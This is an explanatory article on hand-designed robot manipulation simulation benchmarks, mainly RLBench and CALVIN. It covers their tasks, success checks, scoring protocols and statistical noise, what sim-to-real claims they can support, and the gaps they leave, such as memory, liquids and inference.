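# Limits of hand-designed and randomised simulation benchmarks for robot manipulation

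## What is a robot simulation benchmark, and why use one?

A robot simulation benchmark is a set of tasks for a simulated robot in a computer model of the physical world, with fixed rules for starting and scoring each attempt. Research groups use them to compare programs for robot manipulation, in which an arm grasps, moves and places objects. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced 100 hand-designed tasks for a simulated arm on a table, from reaching for a target to emptying a dishwasher. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) introduced 34 tasks at a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door and coloured blocks, and tested whether a robot could follow several written instructions in a row.

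A household robot arm beside a kitchen counter might have to put a mug in a drawer. It must find the mug, open the drawer, grasp the mug, carry it to the drawer, lower it in and let go.

### Policies, demonstrations and success rates

The program that controls the arm is its policy. Yang, Eppner and colleagues write it as a function π: O → A, from observations to actions, in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025). For the mug task, an observation is the camera images, the arm's joint angles and the instruction. An action is a small step, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing its fingers. A policy in CALVIN sends 30 commands a second. Each command changes the scene and therefore the next image, which is why Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe physical interaction as a closed loop in *Physical AI* (2026). If the mug slips, the next images show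 it, and a good policy tries the grasp again.

Many policies learn by imitating demonstrations. To record a demonstration, a person steers the arm by remote control or a planning program computes a path for it, and a recorder stores what the cameras showed and which movement followed. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the simplest method, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a chosen model π to make the total of L(π(o), a) as small as possible over all pairs of observation o and action a in a dataset D of demonstrations. The loss L measures how far the predicted action π(o) is from the demonstrated action a.

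The textbook names covariate shift as a main obstacle to trusting policies trained this way. The situations a policy reaches when it runs differ from those in its training data. Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre wide of the mug. No demonstrator put it there, so the policy's next prediction is less reliable, the gripper drifts further, and the errors add up. Researchers therefore cannot judge a policy by its prediction error on recordings alone and have to run it. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of six versions of a policy for a Google robot in which low error on recordings correlated only weakly with success on the real robot, with a Pearson correlation of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match.

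Much recent work uses vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are networks first trained on large collections of images and text, then trained on robot data to output movements. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) gives OpenVLA, Octo and π0.5 as examples. Researchers hope that a network that already connects the word "mug" with pictures of mugs will need fewer demonstrations to work with an unfamiliar mug. General-purpose coding agents are a newer alternative to learned policies. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had such agents control simulated robots by sending movements directly, writing a control program or training their own policy. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of 456 deliberately hard tasks when it had only sensor readings.

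An episode is one attempt at a task from one starting arrangement. A policy that succeeds in k of n episodes has a success rate of k/n. Most benchmark tables report this rate.

### What a simulator computes and what a benchmark adds

A simulator has two main parts, a physics engine and a renderer. The physics engine advances the scene in short time steps. At each step, it uses the positions, speeds and masses of all the bodies, and the forces of motors, gravity and contact, to calculate where everything will be a moment later. In simulation, whether the mug stays in the gripper depends on numbers that somebody entered, such as the friction between the finger pads and the glaze. The renderer then generates an image for each virtual camera, and the policy receives these in place of real camera images.

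Physics engines simulate some materials much better than others. According to *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), which compares NVIDIA's own simulator with its competitors, MuJoCo and PyBullet focus mainly on rigid bodies, and CoppeliaSim only approximates cloth. CALVIN runs on PyBullet, and RLBench on V-REP, since renamed CoppeliaSim. These engines suit tasks with a mug and a drawer, but a tea towel in the same drawer would be much harder to simulate.

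A benchmark turns a simulator into a test by adding scenes, tasks, a success check, a protocol and usually a stock of demonstrations. The success check is normally a short hand-written rule. For putting a mug in a drawer, the rule might be that the mug's centre is inside the drawer and the gripper is open. The simulator can check this automatically because it stores the exact position of every object, whereas on a real counter a person would have to check by eye.

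Rules like this are easy to get wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, used a language-model pipeline to search the success checks of three recent benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, for cases where the result contradicts the task instruction. They confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty counted an unfinished task as a success, and 21 counted a finished task as a failure. One check required a computer mouse to be horizontally near a stand and the gripper to have been commanded to open, so it recorded a success while the gripper still held the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand. The mug rule above has a similar flaw, since an "open" command can come before the release. Song and colleagues did not audit RLBench or CALVIN, so their count cannot be extended to those suites.

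The protocol fixes everything else, including which demonstrations a policy may train on, how many episodes it gets, how long each may last, whether it may try again, and what information it receives. These choices can matter as much as the task. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra twice on 391 tasks, with the same starting scenes, time limits and success rules. It solved 77% with full access to the simulator's internal state and unlimited restarts, but only 30% with sensor readings alone and, on most tasks, no restarts. It is therefore hard to interpret a success rate without knowing its protocol, or to compare rates from different protocols.

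### Why researchers test in simulation

James and colleagues gave repeatability as their reason for creating RLBench. Every laboratory has its own robot, table, cameras and lighting, so a success rate from one is hard to reproduce in another. Earlier efforts tried to standardise the physical setup. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, note that shared object sets such as YCB leave lighting, camera placement and workspace to each group, and that competitions avoided this problem by bringing everybody to one site. With a simulated kitchen, any group can download the same scene, start two policies from exactly the same mug position and compare the results without owning the robot arm.

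Trials on real robots also take a lot of time and labour. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, observe that most studies with real robots report only 20 to 40 trials, because people must reset the scene and log the result each time. The standard error of a success rate S over n independent trials is √(S(1−S)/n), so a policy that succeeds in half of 20 trials has a 95% margin of about 22 percentage points either way. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each. If a real trial took two minutes with its reset, that comparison would take one robot almost 24 hours.

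Simulated trials can run in parallel and reset themselves, so researchers can run many more of them than real trials. The two-armed benchmark *DuoBench* (2026) uses 300 simulated episodes for each policy and task, but only 15 real ones. When a policy failed all 15 real attempts at a task, the 95% interval for its true success rate still ran from 0 to 20%. The difference grows when researchers deliberately change the scene. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varies colours, lighting, camera positions and other features across 20 RLBench tasks, which produces 235 test sets of 25 episodes, or 5,875 episodes for each policy. At two minutes per episode, one robot would need more than eight days of continuous work to test a single policy. Some real tests are large, such as the more than 3,000 attempts made with Google's *RT-1* (2022) policy, but few groups have the resources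 to run them.

Simulation is also safer. A policy early in training may crush the mug, hit the counter or jam the drawer. On a real robot, these failures can damage equipment or leave the robot unable to continue, but a simulator can reset the scene for the next episode.

Building simulated scenes, however, takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues point out that an exact digital copy of a real place usually needs artists to model shapes and materials by hand, and that properties such as friction and centre of mass are hard to measure. Rerunning an existing scene is much easier than building a new one, which is one reason benchmark scenes tend to resemble each other.

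### Three claims about simulation and reality

According to *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), a simulated benchmark is useful only when its outcomes remain informative about real robots. James and colleagues had a less strict standard. They accepted that solutions found in simulation might not run as well in the real world, but still thought it worthwhile to find the limits of learning methods in a controlled setting. Both positions are reasonable, but they need different evidence, and the phrase "transfers to the real world" can refer to at least three separate claims.

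| Claim | Where training data come from | Where the test takes place | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-real transfer | Simulation | Real robot | The trained policy works outside the simulator |
| Real-to-sim evaluation | Real robot | Simulation, with real tests for comparison | Simulated scores can stand in for real ones |
| Agreement between separately trained policies | One policy in each world | Each policy in its own world | The same changes of scene do similar damage in both |
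| An RLBench or CALVIN score alone | Simulation | The same simulator | The method works in that simulator |

*RoboStep* (2026) is a clear example of sim-to-real transfer. It trained policies only in simulated reconstructions of real scenes, without demonstrations or real-world feedback, then tested them on four physical tasks, with three blocks of ten real trials for each task and policy setting. One task was to close a laptop, and a trial succeeded if the hinge angle was below 10 degrees. In the mug example, the same approach would mean training entirely in a simulated kitchen and then counting how many real mugs end up in a real drawer.

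In real-to-sim evaluation, by contrast, the policy has learned from recordings of a real arm, and the simulator is used only to test it. Li and colleagues ask that if policy A beats policy B on the real robot, it should also do so in simulation, so that a developer can tell which changes are improvements. The simulator need not reproduce each real success rate. *RT-1* made the same point two years earlier, arguing that this use demands less accuracy than sim-to-real transfer does and that even a large gap in absolute scores is tolerable if the order holds. In the paired tests of *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points, yet comparisons between the policies carried over. Such a simulator could help someone choose between two mug-handling policies, but not predict how many mugs will break.

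Pumacay and colleagues trained one copy of a policy called PerAct in simulation on four tasks, and another on five real demonstrations of each of the same tasks. They then made matching changes to the scene in both settings. The two sets of success rates agreed moderately, with an R² of 0.614, meaning that a straight-line fit to one set accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Pumacay and colleagues conclude that entrants to their simulated challenge can expect similar generalisation on real robots, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Each copy was tested only in the setting where it was trained, and both were the same type of policy, so the test could not show whether a simulator ranks different policies correctly. Gao and colleagues also make this last point in their survey.

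An RLBench or CALVIN score provides none of this evidence. Usually the demonstrations, training and testing all take place in one simulator, and nobody runs a physical robot. The score may still separate a strong learning method from a weak one, but it takes paired real trials to find out whether the methods would rank in the same order on a physical arm.

### The tested range and the range of interest

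Even inside the simulator, a benchmark score measures performance only over the distribution of environments that the benchmark uses. Badithela and colleagues define the performance of a policy as an average, μ = E[Y(X)]. X is an environment (a particular mug, drawer, lighting and starting position) drawn at random from some distribution, and Y(X) is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average is defined only once the distribution is specified. In a benchmark, the scenes the designers built and the random variation they allowed determine the distribution, even if they don't describe it that way. People who read the score usually care about a different distribution, such as the kitchens where the robot might work.

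Suppose a benchmark covers a share w of the situations of interest, and the policy succeeds there at rate s. Its overall rate is then

μ = w·s + (1 − w)·u,

where u is its success rate everywhere else. With w = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the overall rate could be anything from 9% to 99%. More simulated episodes make s more precise and leave u exactly as unknown as before. To read 90% as the policy's general ability is to assume that u is close to s, and the benchmark has not tested that.

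The assumption is weakest where the scene changes the nature of the task. Yang and colleagues give the example of the instruction "retrieve the mug". If the mug is in front of the robot, the task is a single grasp. If it is in a closed cabinet in a large kitchen, the robot must work out where mugs are likely to be, open doors and search. A success rate from the easy scene therefore carries little information about the hard one. An average can also hide differences within the tested scenes. A policy that scores 50% might succeed half the time wherever the mug stands, or it might always succeed on the left of the counter and never on the right.

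Pumacay and colleagues complain that most studies evaluate robots in settings that closely resemble, or even duplicate, those used for training. CALVIN was an attempt to do better. In its hardest test, a policy trains in three environments and is tested in a fourth, which Mees and colleagues write "aligns well with test-time expectations for service robots" in everyday environments. But all four environments contain the same kind of desk, with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three plain blocks, and the fourth differs in its textures and the positions of its fixtures. A policy that passes has handled a familiar drawer in a new position and colour, but has not been tested on sticking drawers, cluttered counters or mugs.

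## How do RLBench and CALVIN set tasks and count success?

In both RLBench and CALVIN, a simulated Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm with a two-finger gripper, handles objects on a flat surface, and code checks whether it has succeeded. RLBench has many short, unrelated tasks with demonstrations from a planning program, and each attempt counts separately. CALVIN has a few dozen tasks at one kind of desk. Its demonstrations are recordings of people playing there, and its main score depends on how many instructions a policy can carry out in a row.

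### One table and 100 tasks

James and colleagues built RLBench to compare learned policies with traditional robot software on equal terms, to test how well robots learn new tasks from a few demonstrations, and to make it easy for other people to add tasks. In a sample of 75 tasks, the demonstrations lasted between 100 and 1,000 time steps. Emptying the dishwasher is one of the longer tasks, because the arm has to open the door, slide out the tray, grasp a plate and lift it out.

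Every RLBench task uses the same basic scene, with the arm fixed to a wooden table under three lights. Two cameras view the scene from over the arm's shoulder, and a third is mounted on its wrist. The task's objects appear in the middle of the workspace. The gripper always starts empty, so a task that needs a tool begins with picking it up, as it would in a home.

RLBench has three levels, which are task, variation and episode. A task such as stacking blocks has one or more variations, which usually differ in the target object or colour. Each variation can produce any number of episodes, which differ in object positions. James and colleagues added variations because people can reasonably disagree about whether "pick up the apple" and "pick up the banana" are one task or two. Variations also save work, since a designer who has built a task can usually vary its colours or counts with little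 extra effort, while adding a new kind of action takes much more.

Each task has two files. A model file for the simulator holds the objects and a series of waypoints, which are gripper poses the designer placed by hand. A short Python file connects the objects to the benchmark, sets up the variations and defines success.

James and colleagues print the roughly twenty-line Python file for taking the lid off a saucepan. When the task loads, the code finds the lid and a virtual proximity sensor named "success" in the model file, and marks the lid as something the gripper can hold. It then registers two conditions: the gripper is holding the lid, and the sensor detects the lid. At the start of each episode, RLBench moves the task to a random position and supplies the instruction "take lid off the saucepan". The episode ends in success once both conditions are met. The file declares a single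 variation, so every episode has the same goal.

Requiring a grasp is sensible because it rules out knocking the lid off. But the two conditions check nothing else, so a policy could tip the pan over on the way and still pass. It also never has to put the lid down.

RLBench generates its demonstrations from the waypoints. A planning program called a motion planner moves the arm through them in order. It can do this wherever the task appears on the table, so the supply of demonstrations is unlimited. Their variety is much more limited, because each demonstration of a variation follows the same designer-written plan and does not show how to recover from a slip.

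RLBench's validation tool checks each new task by having a planner try to collect demonstrations, and the task passes only if the planner rarely fails. This keeps out broken tasks, but it also limits RLBench to tasks that a planner can solve by moving through a prepared series of poses.

James and colleagues proposed a contest for the finished benchmark, holding out 10% of the tasks and leaving the rest for training. A system would receive 1, 5 or 20 demonstrations of a held-out task, with no other prior knowledge of it, and then attempt new episodes. Earlier studies of learning from few demonstrations had counted putting a peach in a red bowl and putting an apple in a green bowl as different tasks. Held-out RLBench tasks would have been a much harder test of whether experience helps with new tasks.

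### The 18-task test

The best-known RLBench scores come from a different test, which has no held-out tasks. *Perceiver-Actor* (2022), the paper that introduced the PerAct policy, selected 18 tasks and modified some of them to add variations, giving 249 variations in total. A single policy learns all 18 tasks from 10 or 100 demonstrations of each, then attempts 25 episodes per task. Each episode scores either 0 or 100, and the policy has at most 25 steps to finish. The objects are the same in training and testing, but the policy must handle new positions, randomly chosen goals and new combinations of colours, shapes and sizes.

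The 249 variations are spread very unevenly across the 18 tasks. *RVT* (2023), which used the same tasks, lists 60 variations for stacking blocks and 50 for pushing buttons. These two tasks account for 44% of the variations, while eight others have only two or three each. The stacking variations differ in the number and colour of blocks, as in "stack 2 red blocks" and "stack 4 purple blocks", and 25 test episodes can cover fewer than half of the 60.

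A step in this test is much larger than a step in CALVIN, where a policy sends small movements 30 times a second. RLBench policies usually look at the scene and predict the gripper's pose at the next keyframe. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) defines a keyframe as a moment in a demonstration when the gripper opens or closes, the joints almost stop, or the recording ends. A motion planner moves the arm to the predicted pose, and the policy then looks at the scene again.

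Splitting the work between policy and planner affects what the score means. Since the demonstrations came from hand-placed waypoints, many keyframes probably coincide with those waypoints, and the policy is largely learning where the designer would have put the next one. The planner handles the movement in between. If it fails, *Hi3R-VLA* counts the episode as a failure even when the predicted pose was reasonable. *PointACT* (2026) uses 100 episodes per task because the planner can make results vary considerably from run to run. *Perceiver-Actor* acknowledges that its policy depends on the planner and would be hard to extend to a hand with several fingers.

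Scores on the 18 tasks have risen quickly. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) collects results for policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task. An early method called C2F scored 20.1%, PerAct 49.4%, RVT 62.9% and the best policy on the list, EquAct, 89.4%. *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score found for 2026, 93.7%, which is the mean of five runs of 25 episodes per task.

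Small gaps near the top of this list mean little. If the 450 episodes were independent, the measured score of a policy with a true success rate of 90% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. For example, Li, Chapin and colleagues list the older BridgeVLA policy at 88.2%, while Li, Zhu and colleagues report 90.5%. Scores on individual tasks are noisier still, because each task has only 25 episodes and each episode is worth four percentage points.

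The phrase "on RLBench" can also refer to several different tests. *PolarNet* (2023) describes set-ups with 10, 74 and 18 tasks, the 74 being all the tasks that could run successfully. A 10-task test that includes closing a laptop lid and watering plants is still in use. On that test, *UMR* (2026) reports an average of 85.7%, the best among the policies it compares and 3.4 points ahead of PointACT, although its policy did much worse than PointACT at putting a phone on its base (78% against 99%). The 85.7% average can't be directly compared with another policy's 93.7% on the 18 tasks, because the tasks are different.

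Inputs and training data vary too. PerAct received images with depth from four noiseless cameras, whereas *Hi3R-VLA* uses only the front camera. *HDFlow* (2026) trains on the usual 100 successful demonstrations per task plus 50 deliberately failed ones, so a higher score could come from the extra data as well as from a better method.

### CALVIN's desks, tasks and play data

CALVIN has far fewer kinds of object than RLBench. Its four versions of the same desk, A, B, C and D, differ only in their textures and the positions of their fixtures. The desk, the arm and the fixed camera are in the same place in all four. Mees and colleagues deliberately kept the three blocks plain because they considered instruction-following with continuous control hard enough already. They said they would add more realistic and diverse objects if progress required it.

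CALVIN defines each of its 34 tasks as a change in the simulator's state between the first and last moment of a sequence, so the policy can use any movement that produces that change. To open the drawer, the policy must pull it out by at least 10 centimetres. To turn a block to the right, it must rotate the block clockwise by more than 60 degrees without tilting it by more than 30. To lift a block from the desk, the gripper must start without touching it, then grasp it and raise it at least 5 centimetres.

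CALVIN's 34 tasks include fewer than 34 distinct skills. Twenty-one of them consist of rotating, pushing or lifting a block of a named colour, with separate entries for red, blue and pink. Ignoring colour leaves 20 tasks. Telling the blocks apart is still part of the test, since the baseline policy sometimes made the right movement with the wrong block.

CALVIN's training data are 24 hours of "play", about six hours at each desk. Three untrained people steered the arm with a virtual-reality headset. They did not know what the tasks would be, and their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects off the table. Play is messier than RLBench's planned demonstrations, with clumsy movements and second attempts. Mees and colleagues regard these as useful because a policy can learn from them how to try again. But some actions are rare, especially those possible only after another task,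 such as taking a block out of the drawer.

Mees and colleagues also used the success rules to label the recorded data. They sampled windows of 64 frames, or about two seconds, and kept those in which a task was completed by the end but not in the first half. They labelled each of these with one of about 11 phrasings of the instruction for that task. Only 1% of the recorded data has an instruction.

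Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that, because the labelled segments are short, they often begin partway through the movement. A segment for lifting a block may start with the gripper already above the block, so a policy that learns only from such segments may get no examples of moving the gripper there.

CALVIN has three combinations of training and test desks:

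- **D→D:** the policy trains and is tested at desk D.
- **ABCD→D:** it trains at all four desks, including the one used for testing.
- **ABC→D:** it trains at three desks and is tested at the fourth, which it has never seen.

### From single tasks to chains of five

The simpler of CALVIN's two tests evaluates each task separately, with 10 attempts per task. Each attempt starts from the first state of a recorded demonstration that was not used in training, and the wording of the instruction is also new. Starting from a recording guarantees that the task is possible, but the starting state can also reveal the task. For example, if the arm starts beside the drawer handle, the policy has a strong hint before it receives the instruction.

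The harder test uses 1,000 chains of five instructions, such as "open drawer", "push block in drawer", "pick object from drawer", "stack blocks" and "close drawer". Mees and colleagues removed impossible or circular chains and those that repeated very similar steps. The arm returns to a neutral position before each chain but not between its steps, so each step starts from the state the previous one left. The policy receives the next instruction only if it completes the current one, so the first failure ends the chain (*RoboSeed*, 2026). *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) allows the policy up to 360 time steps per instruction. That is 12 seconds at 30 commands a second, which may leave time for a second attempt after a missed grasp.

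The original paper's baseline, multi-context imitation learning (MCIL), learns from play by treating each state that a person reached as the goal of the movements that led there. When trained and tested at desk D, it succeeded in 53.9% of single-task attempts. In the chains, it completed the first step 48.9% of the time and all five steps 0.08% of the time. That is less than one chain in 1,000, so the figure must be an average over repeated runs. With the same camera in the ABC→D test, it completed two steps in 0.2% of chains and never completed three.

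CALVIN's main score, average tasks completed or ATC, gives credit for partial progress. Let L be the number of instructions that a policy completes in a chain before its first failure. ATC is the mean of L over all the chains. Since a chain adds one to the total for every step it passes, the mean is also the sum of five shares:

ATC = P(L ≥ 1) + P(L ≥ 2) + P(L ≥ 3) + P(L ≥ 4) + P(L ≥ 5).

If every step succeeded independently with the same probability p, this would become

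ATC = p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵.

With p = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590, or about 3.69, and the policy finishes 59% of its chains. With p = 0.985, the sum is about 4.78 and the policy finishes 93%. ATC rises by about 1.1 as the failure rate per step falls from 10% to 1.5%. Near the maximum of 5, a small rise in ATC can mean a large proportional drop in failures.

Real policies do not follow the formula exactly. The table compares four policies' results with those expected if steps were independent. The MCIL figures come from Mees and colleagues, the DP3 and SeeR-Large figures from Li, Chapin and colleagues, and the remaining row from *RoboSeed*.

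| Policy | First step completed | All five completed | ATC | All five, if each step succeeded as often as the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIL (D→D) | 48.9% | 0.08% | 0.65 | 2.8% |
| DP3 (ABC→D) | 53.9% | 29.0% | 2.00 | 4.5% |
| Policy in *RoboSeed* | 88.9% | 57.1% | 3.63 | 55.5% |
| SeeR-Large (ABC→D) | 96.3% | 74.0% | 4.28 | 82.8% |

The *RoboSeed* policy comes close to the prediction. SeeR-Large falls short of it because later steps are harder. Among the chains that reached each step, its success rate fell from 96.3% at the first step to 92.2% at the fifth. DP3 exceeds the prediction. It failed the first step in almost half the chains, but 83% of those that passed the first step also passed the second, probably because some chains suited it much better than others. A policy that completed every step 71% of the time would have the same ATC as DP3, 2.00, but would finish only 18% of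 its chains, against 29% for DP3. Papers that give all five shares are therefore more informative than those that give only the mean.

### How CALVIN scores have risen

Li, Chapin and colleagues list ATC scores for the ABC→D test that rise from 0.31 for MCIL to 2.48 for RoboFlamingo, 3.06 for GR-1 and 4.28 for SeeR-Large. By mid-2026, the best scores Jiang and colleagues could find were 4.52 for D→D, 4.78 for ABC→D and 4.80 for ABCD→D. They left out policies refined by reinforcement learning (practice by trial and error).

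Mees and colleagues described ABC→D as the hardest of the three tests, yet its best score is now higher than the best score on D→D. Different policies set these records, so they do not prove that an unseen desk is easier than a familiar one. But ABC→D provides about three times as much training data, which may now matter more than seeing the test desk in advance. It is also the most commonly used of the three, according to Jiang and colleagues, so more groups may have tuned their methods to it.

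The formula can also be used to estimate the noise in the score. With independent steps, the variance of L is p + 3p² + 5p³ + 7p⁴ + 9p⁵ − ATC². At p = 0.96, where ATC is about 4.43, this gives a 95% margin of roughly ±0.08 over 1,000 chains. *SMILE* (2026) reports a score of 4.42, compared with 4.44 for a policy called DreamVLA, a gap far too small to show which is better. Speed is a more useful comparison, since the SMILE version needs 13 milliseconds of computing per action and DreamVLA needs 193.

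As in RLBench, a record depends on the rules of the comparison. *IGRD* (2026) claims a new state of the art on ABC→D with an ATC of 4.02, well below the scores above. The claim covers only policies that use the fixed camera and the instruction, without the gripper camera.

CALVIN's test has also changed over time. In the notes to its code, Mees, Hermann and colleagues record new success criteria for pushing and lifting, new starting states for the evaluation and small changes to the mix of tasks in the chains. They also corrected instruction labels in the ABC and ABCD data. They warn that rendering images on the graphics card instead of the main processor slightly alters the textures, which matters when testing a policy trained on the earlier images. Differences between early and recent scores may therefore be partly due to changes in the test.

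### What the scores do measure

A high score on the 18 RLBench tasks is evidence that one policy has learned 18 different tasks from a modest number of examples and can find the right gripper pose when familiar objects stand in new places. The policy also has to use the instruction. In the drawer task, the three handles look identical and only the instruction specifies which drawer to open. *Perceiver-Actor* reports that, with 100 demonstrations per task, PerAct opened the correct drawer 80% of the time, while a version without the instruction managed 28%, about what guessing would give. Some tasks also require precision, and every policy in that 2022 comparison scored near zero at inserting a peg and stacking cups, where an error of a few centimetres or degrees can ruin the attempt. The score is much weaker evidence about the movement between poses, which the planner handles, and no evidence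 about objects the policy has never seen.

CALVIN tests movement, because the policy has to steer the arm continuously. It also tests whether the policy can understand new wordings of familiar instructions and continue from the state its earlier actions have left. Most single-task tests don't measure this last ability, which is why a policy that succeeded on 53.9% of single tasks could almost never complete five in a row. The rise in ATC from below 1 to almost 5 is a large improvement in these abilities on CALVIN's desks.

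The 1,000 chains cover a narrower range of starting arrangements than their number might suggest. Jiang and colleagues found that the blocks on the table at desk D always start in the same poses during the test, although the poses vary during training, and that scores fall when the test poses vary too. The objects in the standard test have not become more realistic either. In November 2026, papers were still reporting ATC on the official 1,000 chains, with the same three plain blocks that Mees and colleagues chose when policies could rarely complete five instructions in a row.

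## Which parts of complex tasks do these benchmarks leave out?

Household tasks are often hard in several ways at once. To make tea, a robot has to do many steps in the right order, remember which cupboard holds the cups after closing its door, hold the kettle with one hand while opening it with the other, pour a liquid, and avoid knocking over the milk. It also has to notice when a grasp has failed and try again, and understand that "I could do with something hot" is a request. RLBench and CALVIN include some of these difficulties, mostly in a mild form.

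| Feature of a complex task | RLBench | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Many dependent steps | A few tasks, such as emptying the dishwasher | Chains of five, with a separate instruction for each step |
| Remembering what is out of view | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Tight contact and force | Peg insertion, plugging in a charger | Gripping a door handle while sliding the door |
| Soft or liquid materials | Watering a plant, pouring from cup to cup | None |
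| Two hands | None | None |
| Clutter | Distracting objects in some tasks | Only the three blocks |
| Recovery from mistakes | No examples in the demonstrations | Second attempts in the play data |
| Instructions that need inference | None | None |

The RLBench entries on contact and liquids come from the paper by James and colleagues and from the task list in RoboVerse's *Task Group*, a page that tracks which tasks run in which simulators. Such tasks are a small part of RLBench. CALVIN has a touch sensor as well as cameras, and Mees and colleagues suggest that touch can help the arm keep its grip on the sliding door. When they added touch images to their baseline at desk D, its success on single tasks hardly changed (from 53.9% to 54.2%), and it completed the first step of fewer chains (down from 48.9% to 28.5%). The tasks may not require touch, or that baseline may not have been able to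 use it.

Liquids also need a different success check. In the pouring tasks of ARNOLD, a benchmark with simulated water, the arm has to turn the cup upright again before the checker measures how much water is left in it.

### Counting steps and inference

In *VLABench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to measure how difficult different benchmarks are. Their own has 100 task categories and more than 2,000 objects. Many of its instructions require the policy to infer something. One asks for the national flower of the Netherlands in a vase, so the policy has to know that it is the tulip. In a poker task, the robot must turn over the face-down cards before it can choose the best hand.

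Their difficulty index has three inputs. V is the number of ways in which episodes of a task can differ, out of six: object instance, object category, distracting objects, wording, layout, and textures or background. S is the average number of sub-steps, such as picking, opening or pouring. R is the average number of reasoning steps, such as recalling a fact or inferring an unstated wish. On a scale of 0 to 100, the index is

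DL = 100 × (0.3 × V/6 + 0.3 × S/5 + 0.4 × R/3).

The supplement to *VLABench* gives these values for four benchmarks, including LIBERO, a suite of 130 tabletop tasks:

| Benchmark | V | S | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench | 3 | 2.31 | 0 | 28.86 |
| CALVIN | 2 | 5.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| LIBERO | 2 | 2.16 | 0 | 22.96 |
| VLABench | 6 | 3.66 | 1.78 | 75.96 |

Two of the published numbers have small errors. The main paper lists 17.96 for LIBERO, but the formula gives 22.96. For VLABench, the inputs give about 75.7.

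Zhang and colleagues' index gives reasoning 40 of its 100 points but counts no reasoning steps in any earlier benchmark, so none of those could score above 60. Without the reasoning term, VLABench would have 52 points out of 60, CALVIN 40 and RLBench 29. CALVIN gets full marks for sub-steps because its chains have five instructions, but the policy receives them one at a time and never has to plan their order. The index also has no term for force, liquids, two-handed work or memory. Its step counts are useful, but the total mainly reflects what VLABench was designed to test.

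Zhang and colleagues then trained five VLAs on 200 demonstrations per task and tested them on 250 episodes in each of six settings. With familiar objects and direct instructions, the best policy succeeded in 13.2% of episodes. The best result was 6.0% with unfamiliar object categories, 5.2% when the instruction required common sense, and 6.8% when its wording was new and more complex. No policy succeeded at a new task that needed similar movements. On the long composite tasks, the best policy succeeded in 2.0% of episodes.

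These results are weak evidence about reasoning, because the same policies failed more than 86% of the easiest episodes. Zhang and colleagues blame most of the failures on inaccurate basic movements. All five policies also date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to newer policies.

### Tasks that need memory

A task is Markovian if the current observation is enough to choose the best next action, as in opening a visible drawer. *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026) describes RLBench, CALVIN and LIBERO as predominantly Markovian, so a policy with no memory can do well on them. In a real kitchen, the best action can differ even when the image is the same. For example, if a robot has put a mug in one of two drawers and both are now closed, it can reliably choose the right drawer only by remembering where it put the mug.

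*Beyond Short-Horizon* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleSafe, a benchmark for tasks in which a robot cannot tell from the current camera image what to do next. It consists of lockable safes with 20 different unlocking rules, most of them written by a language model from a few examples. One rule might require a humanoid robot to turn a knob, then a handle, and then open the door. Another might require it to enter a password by moving several parts in a set order. The image does not show how much of the password the robot has already entered, or whether it should now pull a handle or turn it.

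The researchers tested π0, a widely used VLA, with and without a record of the robot's past joint positions. They provided this record either as raw positions or in a compressed form, in which a small network turned it into a sequence made up of only four different codes.

| Test | π0 alone | With raw history | With coded history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step rule, trained separately | 30% | 55% | 80% |
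| Eight-step rule, trained separately | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| All 20 rules, one policy | 25.0% | Not reported | 56.3% |

Adding memory to the same policy, with the same tasks and training demonstrations, more than doubled the average success rate. Not every rule depended on memory. Without it, π0 still succeeded 80% and 75% of the time on two of the simpler rules, where the visible angle of a joint showed how far the task had gone. Many of the failures that remained with memory were slips, misplaced fingers and incomplete turns, so RuleSafe also tests precise movement.

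Other groups have built memory tests, including *RMBench* (2026) and RoboMME. The method in *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 49.2% on RoboMME's 16 tasks, against 44.5% for the earlier method they compared it with. According to *Remember what you did?* (2026), these benchmarks consist almost entirely of slow pick-and-place tasks, where the policy has to remember what it saw or which object it handled. They rarely test whether a robot remembers its own physical attempts, such as having already pushed a stuck lid. *HeLM* (2026) adds tasks that require information from an earlier episode. RLBench and LIBERO cannot test this because they reset the scene after every episode.

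### Whole household tasks

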